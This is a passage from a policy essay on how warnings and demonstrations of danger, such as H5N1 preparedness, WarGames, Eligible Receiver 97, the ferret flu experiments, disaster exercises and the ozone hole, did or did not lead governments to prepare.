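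After the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, critics accused the WHO of having exaggerated the danger, and preparedness competed with other priorities for shrinking budgets. HHS did not replace most of the respirators it had handed out in 2009. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators the country would need in a severe pandemic.

COVID-19 also showed how closely the planners had tailored their work to flu. The antiviral drugs and the H5N1 vaccine were useless against a coronavirus. Laboratories had reliable flu tests, but the CDC's first COVID-19 test kits were faulty, and for weeks officials could not tell how far the disease had spread. Tom Bossert, who had worked on preparedness under Bush and advised President Trump on homeland security, told Good Morning America that each year it had become harder to justify the money and staff.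 In his view, preparedness needs a yearly budget and institutions that can survive a change of president.

The preparations that lasted until 2020 were mostly laws and knowledge. Governors closed schools and banned gatherings much as the 2007 guidance had proposed, but many schools stayed closed far longer than the twelve weeks in the guidance. The legal protection that Congress had given manufacturers in 2005 covered the COVID-19 vaccines. BARDA paid for much of their development, including Moderna's, and companies delivered the first doses within a year. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, so the preparation was clearly inadequate. But the response would have been slower without it, and by 2020 BARDA and the legal protection mattered more than the stockpiles.

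### H5N1 since 2024

H5N1 never went away. By August 2025 the WHO had recorded about 990 human cases since 2003, nearly half of them fatal. A newer form of the virus reached North America at the end of 2021, and well over 100 million American poultry died of it or were culled. In March 2024 the Department of Agriculture confirmed it in dairy cows in Texas and Kansas, which surprised most flu specialists. By mid-2025 it had infected more than 1,000 herds in 17 states. Seventy Americans had caught it, mostly workers on dairy and poultry farms. Most had only sore eyes or mild symptoms, but a patient in Louisiana died in January 2025. The virus still showed no sign of spreading steadily between people.

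Officials could now draw on the pandemic planning of 2005. The government ordered 4.8 million finished doses of H5 vaccine from the company that runs a cell-culture factory HHS had helped build in North Carolina. HHS also awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025 to develop messenger RNA vaccines for pandemic flu, which manufacturers can produce faster than vaccines grown in eggs or cells. In December 2024 the Department of Agriculture ordered national testing of milk.

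The new administration then cut back. In February 2025 it announced a $1 billion plan against bird flu, but chiefly to lower the price of eggs. HHS was reviewing the Moderna award while specialists at a summit of the Scowcroft Institute (2025) in Washington were discussing the lessons of a year of H5N1, and it cancelled the award in May. In July the CDC ended its emergency response to the virus, citing a fall in cases, and in August HHS began to wind down 22 other messenger RNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

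By DeLeo's preferred measure, the signal was much stronger than in 2005. The United States had 70 cases, compared with none in 2005, and the virus was spreading among mammals that people handle every day. Yet funding fell. This was partly because the illness was mild, and farm workers with sore eyes are less frightening than a disease that kills half its patients. Politics also contributed, because after COVID-19 many Americans distrusted health officials and messenger RNA vaccines in particular. People had also been calling H5N1 the next pandemic for more than twenty years, which made new warnings easier to ignore.

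## Dangers shown on purpose in films, exercises and experiments

People sometimes demonstrate a danger on purpose, by acting it out in a film, testing it in an exercise or creating it in a laboratory, instead of waiting for a chance event like the comet that hit Jupiter or the H5N1 infections in Hong Kong. These capability demonstrations are the closest precedents for tests of what AI can do. However, the audience may suspect that the people staging the demonstration have an ulterior motive, and the demonstration can make the danger worse.

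### WarGames and the president's question

The film *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. A teenager in the film dials into the computers of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, mistakes a simulation of nuclear war for a game, and nearly starts a real war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening, according to *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's log of his activities. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

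Lasker tells this story in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. The article also quotes the best-known account of what happened next, from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. At a White House meeting on 8 June, Reagan put down his notes, described the plot to officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and meetings, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and communications, on 17 September 1984.

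The records support only part of this story. The White House log confirms the screening and lists three meetings with members of Congress about arms control on 7 and 8 June, so Reagan had the opportunity to talk about the film with them. In his entry for the day, published as *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), he notes which congressional leaders stayed away but does not mention the film. This omission proves little, since the entry is a single paragraph that also covers other subjects. Other people, including Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, remember him retelling the plot. But the question to Vessey and the general's reply rest on Kaplan's account. Weinberg remembers Nancy Reagan asking almost the same question when the film ended.

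When the film came out, the government already had a policy on protecting telecommunications, which President Carter had issued as a directive in 1977. Agencies had been fighting ever since over who should control the subject. The White House issued a related telecommunications directive, *National Security Decision Directive-97*, on 13 June 1983, only nine days after the screening and presumably too soon for the film to have prompted it.

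The most useful evidence is a CIA routing sheet attached to a 1983 draft of NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*. The sheet shows that Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite Carter's directive. At its first meeting, on 29 August, the group received a draft prepared by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. By 6 September the draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, and the CIA official who filled in the sheet thought this changed its scope significantly. Neither the sheet nor the draft mentions the film.

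The timing fits Kaplan's story, but it also fits other explanations. That August, newspapers were reporting that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. Johnson (1999), in the NSA's own history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping, poor security at the Moscow embassy and fears about computers, and doesn't mention *WarGames* in that passage. Johnson's list is not entirely reliable, because it includes the exposure of the Walker spy ring, which did not happen until 1985. The film probably got the president's attention and may have helped add computers to a policy that agencies had been fighting over for years.

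It also helped that Reagan already worried about accidental nuclear war. Someone who watched films with him wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's opposition to nuclear weapons but did not create it. Kingdon would have expected this, since he thought that focusing events work when they strengthen an existing concern. Oddly, this concern about missiles led to a policy about computers.

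### The expert behind the film

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning the government about intruders since the 1960s. He also advised the film's writers. According to Lasker, Ware told them that a hacker could reach NORAD's supposedly isolated computers, because staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

Officials had already seen a demonstration. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked other agencies to test a system meant to separate users with different security clearances. Johnson recounts that the testers broke in so thoroughly that someone took control of the system from a distant terminal. The agency never got permission to use the system as it had planned, but little else changed. The NSA asked for 67 computer security posts in its 1975 budget and got none. The Defense Department did not open a computer security centre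 until January 1981.

The 1983 film reached the president, even though it was fiction and the 1972 test was real. Insiders had learned from the test that one system was unsafe, and some of them concluded that nobody could build a safe one. The film gave people who knew nothing about computers a story they could retell at a meeting.

### Who should hold the remedy

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145, 1984) made the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. In Kaplan's account, Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, supplied Vessey's answer. Latham was then put in charge of drafting the directive and gave the job to his old agency.

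Congress did not dispute the danger. A House subcommittee had held hearings and, five months before Reagan signed the directive, sent its parent committee a report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was a positive step and broadly in line with what the subcommittee wanted. But many members did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) applied the directive to federal information that was not secret, which must have increased their suspicion.

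In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, had promoted. It left the NSA in charge of national security systems and gave the rest of the government's computers to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a division of work that has lasted. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

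The film also affected criminal law. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, in 1984. Congress replaced those laws in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law against hacking. The young hackers from Milwaukee were again an obvious alternative cause, and one of them testified to Congress in September 1983.

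### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Defense Department tested whether a hostile country could disable its networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team Activation for Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997) set up a team to respond to the exercise from 9 June. An NSA "red team" played attackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes declassified papers showing that the red team used ordinary equipment and software that anyone could find on the internet, and broke into military networks deeply enough to seriously disrupt command and control. Keith Abernethy, one of the red team's leaders, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have.

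Other parts of the exercise were pretence. The organisers staged a hijacking at sea and invented hostage-takings at satellite stations. They also imagined attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that these attacks were a tabletop game, whereas the team actually broke into the computers of the US Pacific Command. The exercise therefore did not prove that the NSA could black out eight cities. It was good evidence about the military's networks but much weaker evidence about the power grid.

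The weaknesses were already known. A year earlier, Senate staff had described in *Security in Cyberspace* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1996) how heavily the armed forces relied on vulnerable computers. A presidential commission on critical infrastructure was also at work, and slides from the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list continued support for it among the next steps. After the exercise, commanders at Pacific Command could no longer assume, as they could with a general warning, that the problem lay in somebody else's network.

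Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the body that became US Cyber Command. However, this took eighteen months, and a real attack came first. In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders broke into a series of military computers while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise and traced it to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that the intrusions confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, and that the military still had no effective warning system.

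Hackcurio's *They Now Know That the Horse Is Out of the Barn* credits Solar Sunrise and similar intrusions with finally persuading other defence officials to put one organisation in charge. In December 1998 the department created the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which was led by General John Campbell and reported to the deputy secretary of defence. The department also introduced alert levels for computer attacks, modelled on those for war, and the exercise had sped up their introduction. After several reorganisations the task force became part of Cyber Command, which has had the same rank as the military's other major commands since 2018.

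Kingdon's remark about plane crashes fits this sequence. Officials might have dismissed the exercise alone as a contest that the NSA had designed to win, or Solar Sunrise alone as a teenage prank, but the two together were much harder to dismiss. The intruders did little damage, so the case still counts as preparation before large-scale harm, although the demonstration needed a near miss to have its full effect.

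### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. Some virologists had begun to think that H5N1 would never spread easily between mammals, because it had not done so in so many years. The experiments were strong evidence against that view, though they did not prove that the altered viruses would spread between people or that similar ones would arise in nature.

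Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and alarming press reports followed. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. It had never asked for this before. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

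Hardly anyone doubted the results, but many people misunderstood how deadly the new viruses were. Early reports gave the impression that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Fouchier later clarified that those ferrets had survived. In March the board read revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

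On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the government issued its first policy for reviewing research of this kind. It could move quickly because most of the groundwork had been done years earlier. A National Research Council committee had listed seven types of worrying experiment in 2003, and the board had proposed a system of oversight in 2007. The table shows the American rules from the March policy onward.

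| Date | Change | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must review the research they fund on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins | The dispute over the ferret papers |
| February 2013 | The health department sets conditions for funding work that could make H5N1 more transmissible | Researchers had ended their pause in January |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for experiments expected to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous | Accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials |
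| 2017 | The White House issues guidance in January. In December the health department adopts its own review and the pause ends | Three years of study and debate |
| May 2024 | The White House announces a single, broader policy, to start a year later | COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a new policy within 120 days | The 2024 policy was due to start the next day |

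Only the first two changes clearly follow from the ferret experiments. The laboratory accidents of 2014 made nobody ill, although they might have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, so the funding pause was mostly a response to near misses. By then, critics of the research had a name for what they opposed and several years' experience of arguing against it, both from the ferret dispute. COVID-19 did more to prompt the later changes. If that pandemic began in a laboratory, which remains disputed, those changes were a response to a disaster. Trump's 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy.

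These rules all concern what scientists may do in laboratories. The experiments were meant to show that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but unlike in 2005, there was no rush to buy vaccine or build factories. People decided that the researchers were the more urgent danger.

### Suspicion of whoever stages it

The people best able to demonstrate a danger often gain if others take it seriously. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that many scientists, including the advisers on the 1998 asteroid films, advise film-makers in order to frighten the public into supporting their cause. NIH's position in the ferret dispute was even more awkward, because it had paid for the experiments, its leaders defended them in the *Washington Post*, and it belonged to the department that was writing the rules.

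In the 1980s Congress accepted that government computers were insecure but objected to the NSA's plan to take charge of them. Johnson, writing from inside the agency, complains that the NSA could not overcome congressional distrust even though the hearings revealed its huge technical lead. The directive might have met less resistance if someone whose former agency did not stand to gain had answered Reagan's question, although Brooks would probably have opposed any plan that put the NSA in charge.

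An audience is more likely to trust a demonstration that it can check. The defenders in Eligible Receiver could check what had happened to their own networks without taking the NSA's word for it. The teenagers behind Solar Sunrise provided even better confirmation because they had no interest in whether the Pentagon got a new task force.

### When the demonstration adds to the danger

*WarGames* showed a large audience how to find computers by dialling one telephone number after another, a practice that became known as "war dialling" after the film. Hackers were already doing this, and David Scott Lewis, on whom the writers partly based their hero, had done it as a teenager. The film also made hacking look exciting, but nobody has measured how many break-ins it inspired. Since the method was simple and already in use, the film probably added little to what a serious spy could do.

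The ferret experiments carried two much larger risks. An altered virus might escape from the laboratory, and someone might use the published methods to make another. Because of the second risk, the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. Supporters of publication replied that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to look for, and that other scientists had to be able to check the work. These benefits are real, but a government cannot recall a published paper, even if it closes the laboratory that produced it.

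A demonstration meant to warn of a danger may also help someone to cause it, and the more complete the demonstration, the more it may help. Eligible Receiver largely avoided this problem because the team used tools that attackers already had and found weaknesses that the military could repair.

### Showing it in private

Organisers can show officials the danger in private, so that attackers learn nothing and critics cannot easily accuse the organisers of seeking publicity. The best evidence for this approach is Eligible Receiver, a classified exercise after which a new military organisation was created.

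When a demonstration is secret, almost nobody outside can press officials who do nothing. The 1972 test had no public audience, and little was done for the rest of the decade. After Eligible Receiver, two of its participants wanted to use it to teach the public about computer security. More than twenty years later they were still trying to get the papers released. Michael Sare, who had led the red team, had to file a freedom of information request for documents about his own exercise. Abernethy told Martelle that "politics and agendas" had blocked most of their efforts.

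Secrecy also makes outsiders more suspicious of motives. The journalist George Smith, a sceptic about cyber war, objected in 1998 that the Pentagon kept citing the exercise while refusing to release evidence that others could check. His objection was reasonable, although papers released since largely support the Pentagon's account of its own networks.

In 2011 the biosecurity board wanted to tell the public that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but to share the methods only with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them. Officials could not find a workable way to decide who qualified and to keep the methods from spreading further, which was one reason the papers were published in full. A system for restricting access in this way would have to be in place before the research produces results.

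How much keeping a demonstration private limits its effect depends on who has to act. The Defense Department owned the networks that failed in 1997 and could create a task force on its own authority, so convincing a few senior people was enough. American power grids belong mostly to companies, and making those companies spend money on security may take a law. A secret briefing can persuade a committee chairman, but the chairman then has to ask colleagues and voters to support a costly measure without telling them what was in the briefing.

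## Why most warnings change little, and what the exceptions had in common

Most warnings that governments ignore are public, and officials often agree with them, so secrecy explains only a few of the failures. The usual explanations are that voters do not reward preparation and that people who escape a danger conclude they were never at much risk. Both are partly true, but if they were the whole explanation, nobody would pay to search for asteroids or stockpile flu drugs. Finding out what was different about those cases requires comparing them with equally good warnings that changed little.

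### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward a president's party for money spent before disasters or only for money spent afterwards. They combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for almost every US county across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly payments to people with losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness included flood defences, earthquake planning and training for firefighters. Their model compared each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties, such as always voting Republican or flooding every spring, could not produce the result by themselves. It also removed anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the state of the economy.

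Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only relief that went directly to individuals had this effect. The federal budget was broadly consistent with these incentives, providing an average of $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

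Yet Healy and Malhotra's estimates imply that each extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 in damage in the next four-year election cycle. They estimated that spending 1% more over two cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million.

A levee also protects people in later cycles, but it wears out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% wear a year, so they divided the benefit by about 1.48 for each cycle that passes. The sum 7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + … is about $15 for every dollar spent.

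People often quote the $15 without its wide margin of error. The uncertainty in the 0.105% alone puts the saving in one cycle between about $1.60 and $13, and the true range is probably wider because a hurricane damages many neighbouring counties at once. The $15 is also an average. If governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less than the last one. But even a saving of $1.60 would more than repay the cost within four years.

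It is harder to say why voters ignore such a good investment. If they were simply impatient, spending just before an election should have won more votes than earlier spending, but it did not. If they gave credit to the wrong president, projects that began and ended within one term should have done better, but they did not. Voters did not reward larger projects more either, though these were easier to notice. Healy and Malhotra could not test the explanation closest to the preparedness paradox, which is that a family whose house stays dry cannot tell whether the levee protected it, whereas a family that receives a cheque knows the government helped.

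In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Healy and Malhotra had measured votes rather than opinions, and voters can't reward spending they don't know about. In large national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that a clear majority wanted more prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Survey respondents don't have to pay those taxes or give up that relief, so the ballot measures the study examined are better evidence. Measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as measures on other subjects.

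Politicians seem to misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. Yet when the same researchers told people what their state was spending, respondents thought it should spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports another study that traced opposition to such spending to missing or mistaken information about its benefits, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

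Preparing for disasters wins politicians no votes, whether voters are indifferent or uninformed. But if they are uninformed, publicity could help. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran a programme called Project Impact, which offered 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought in local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. FEMA had not chosen the communities at random, so this is only weak evidence that publicity helped. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

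A disaster somewhere else can also make preparation popular for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. Support was 67% even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly.

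Interest in flood protection fades even among flood victims. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the city's top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection the top concern. The two surveys' questions differed slightly, so the real drop was probably smaller, but it is still remarkable in a city that had flooded three years earlier.

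### Reading a narrow escape

A near miss often makes people less careful, because they mistake their luck for safety. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin tested this with two hypothetical decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the first, in which about 100 people, some of them business students, decided whether to insure a newly bought house against floods in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, a second heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

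People who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public. In a second experiment, participants who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were less willing to leave home before the next one, although all participants had information suggesting that the danger was high.

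The same researchers found in 2012 that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. According to the summary that the security expert Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people take more risks afterwards if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they think of it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in storm season and deep-water oil drilling.

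Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. People take a storm that turns away and leaves no mark as proof of resilience, but a visible sign of the harm it nearly did makes them feel vulnerable. Dillon believes a near miss mainly changes how dangerous the hazard feels, while people's estimate of its likelihood stays about the same. If so, repeating the odds to someone who has just had a lucky escape won't help much.

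These choices were hypothetical, and the evidence from real storms is less clear. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida, carried out over five days in 2019 while Dorian, a category 5 hurricane, was heading towards them. The storm never made landfall there. Some months later, the researchers questioned 255 of the same households again and found them less worried about flooding. People would worry less once the storm had gone, so to show that the near miss had made them complacent, the survey would also have needed to measure their worry before Dorian appeared.

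An older study found no complacency. Dillon recounts that in 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked what those people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found that the unneeded evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

Still, the two interpretations are easy to recognise in politics. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry presented the resilient interpretation to Congress, while regulators based their new rules on the vulnerable one. Clark Chapman also used the vulnerable interpretation to explain the false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11. Because a near miss can be interpreted either way, the side that interprets it first has an advantage.

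### When rulers prepare anyway

Some poor countries prepare for disasters despite having many other needs, which would be hard to explain if voters never rewarded preparation. Mozambique stocks inland areas with boats before floods, and recent cyclones in India have killed far fewer people than earlier ones. In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) compares ten countries in Africa and three in South Asia to explain why some governments prepare and their neighbours do not.

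Bussell argues that rulers prepare when they fear they could lose power over the next disaster. That fear requires a history of serious disasters and an opposition strong enough to exploit another one. Past exposure matters because it lets people judge what preparation achieves. Without an earlier cyclone for comparison, they cannot tell whether good planning or a weak storm spared them. When a severe cyclone approached the Indian state of Odisha in 2013, officials found that people in areas hit in 1999 left days in advance, while the police or other authorities had to force out some people in areas that had escaped. A government also needs enough administrative capacity to carry out its plans.

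Where exposure to a danger is low, Bussell expects governments to have little incentive to prepare if the political opposition is weak, and only slightly more if it is strong. Almost by definition, a society has low exposure to a danger that has never done it large-scale harm. An anticipatory focusing event therefore has to make up for the missing experience, perhaps with experience of a different danger, as Hurricane Katrina did for bird flu in 2005. Bussell's theory is about floods, droughts and storms in poorer countries, though, so it may not apply to American flu policy.

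The public may also be paying less attention to warnings. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the flood of information, falsehood and partisan argument during COVID-19 has made later events less able to hold attention. The study used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after it. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for those before it.

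Each group has only six storms, and hurricanes differ greatly in where they land and what they destroy. People may also have switched from Google to other sources of news. Even if the decline is real, the search data do not show that numbness caused it. But if people are paying less attention to storms that flood towns, they are even less likely to notice a warning when nobody has been harmed.

### Two exercises that came true

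These obstacles explain why most warnings fail, but not what the exceptions had in common. Answering that requires comparing the exceptions with the failures. Even if every successful warning came with a ready remedy, that would mean little if most of the failures had one too. Two American exercises make good comparisons, because in both, officials rehearsed a disaster in detail shortly before a very similar one occurred.

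In July 2004 about 300 local, state and federal officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA paid for the exercise, which Louisiana had wanted for years. In the scenario, a slow category 3 hurricane pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded most of the city and stranded hundreds of thousands of people. The planners estimated that such a storm would kill more than 60,000 people.

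Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. The exercise had forecast far too many deaths, partly because the planners assumed that only about a third of residents would leave in time. They also had not expected the floodwalls to break. Otherwise the exercise was accurate. Rescuers used parts of the draft plan, such as taking people to the nearest high ground first and finding them shelter later. But officials never finished arranging transport for the roughly 100,000 residents without cars, and a shortage of money delayed follow-up meetings.

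Louisiana fixed a problem that a near miss had exposed. In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans, and people trying to leave spent hours in traffic jams before the storm turned away. The state redesigned its plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and in 2005 drivers got out much faster. Officials had seen exactly what was wrong with the roads during Ivan, and they could change the plan themselves. But the near miss did not reveal what would happen to people who had no car and stayed behind.

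Better planning could not have replaced the levees, either. Healy and Malhotra recount that Congress expanded the federal levee programme after Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965. Even after that disaster, the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

The second exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 under HHS, the federal health department. It involved 12 states, 19 federal departments and agencies, and many hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new flu virus, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. By the time officials understood what was happening, it was too late to contain the virus. The projected toll was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital stays and 586,000 deaths.

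The draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, states that did not know how to request supplies, and disagreement over closing schools. It warned that the country could not make enough masks, syringes and other equipment and would have to compete for imports. All of these problems occurred in 2020. The White House later cited a September 2019 executive order on flu vaccines as its response to the exercise, but the order did not address masks or the depleted stockpile.

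Blaming officials for all of this would be unfair. Doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 about five months after the main exercise, too soon for anyone to have built a domestic mask industry. But officials had known about the gap in the stockpile for ten years, so refilling it did not depend on the exercise.

Crimson Contagion and Hurricane Pam are a biased sample, because people remember them for the disasters that followed. If New Orleans had escaped disaster until 2008, hardly anyone would have heard of Pam, and the officials who spent their money on something else might look sensible. Many other exercises must have simulated a catastrophe, changed nothing, and been forgotten because the catastrophe never happened.

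### The ozone hole

Treaties are harder to get than budgets because many governments have to agree. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, studied past "warning shots" to see which led to international agreements. The term comes from writing on AI and means an event that makes an extreme future risk believable, which often includes events that do real harm. The study proposes five conditions for a warning shot to lead to an agreement: an existing institution, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, favourable politics and an available solution.

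The Chernobyl nuclear explosion in April 1986 is the paper's best example of the value of an existing institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, experience in drafting treaties and the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months, governments had agreed on one convention for reporting nuclear accidents and another for helping each other after them. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty because its effects stayed inside the United States. However, American nuclear companies responded to it by setting up a body that became the model for an international association of operators after Chernobyl. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. This may count against the importance of institutions, although the most obvious treaties already existed by 2011.

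The hole in the ozone layer comes much closer than Chernobyl to showing whether a warning without harm is enough, because Chernobyl was itself a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

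The Option Space says that the chemical industry successfully resisted regulation for ten years. This is roughly true of international limits, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, based on the theory, without any dramatic event. Governments then spent years negotiating through the United Nations Environment Programme. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to work towards a protocol with controls, if possible by 1987.

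Two months later, in May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellite pictures soon showed a gap as large as a continent, and "ozone hole" was a phrase anyone could understand. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

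The treaty's framework and timetable were set before the ozone hole was discovered. The cause of the hole was still in dispute when the diplomats met in Montreal, and the results of the flights that firmly tied it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that this uncertainty had kept the hole from playing any formal part in the talks. The 50% cut was a compromise over the older prediction of slow, worldwide thinning, and it was too small to close the hole.

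Industry had also changed its position. The Option Space credits DuPont, the largest producer, with having developed profitable alternatives by then. That is slightly too generous, because DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986. It said then that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created demand. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can business to the 1978 ban and did not want foreign competitors to escape new rules, so a treaty that bound everyone suited them better than another American law. This helps explain why the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, pushed for a strong agreement.

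Even so, the ozone hole probably mattered. Talks on a protocol had been stuck because the United States and the European producers each wanted limits that would cost the other more. The pictures from Antarctica made it embarrassing to leave without an agreement, even if the delegates did not discuss them. The hole's influence is clearer after 1987. Once scientists had established its cause, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely and created a fund to help poorer countries do so. Every country has since ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

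The ozone hole qualifies as an anticipatory focusing event because hardly anyone lives beneath it and most of the predicted cancers were decades away. It strengthened a treaty that was already planned. If it had appeared in 1975, when there was no convention, no timetable and no major producer in favour, the same pictures might have led to little more than a research programme.

### Testing the conditions

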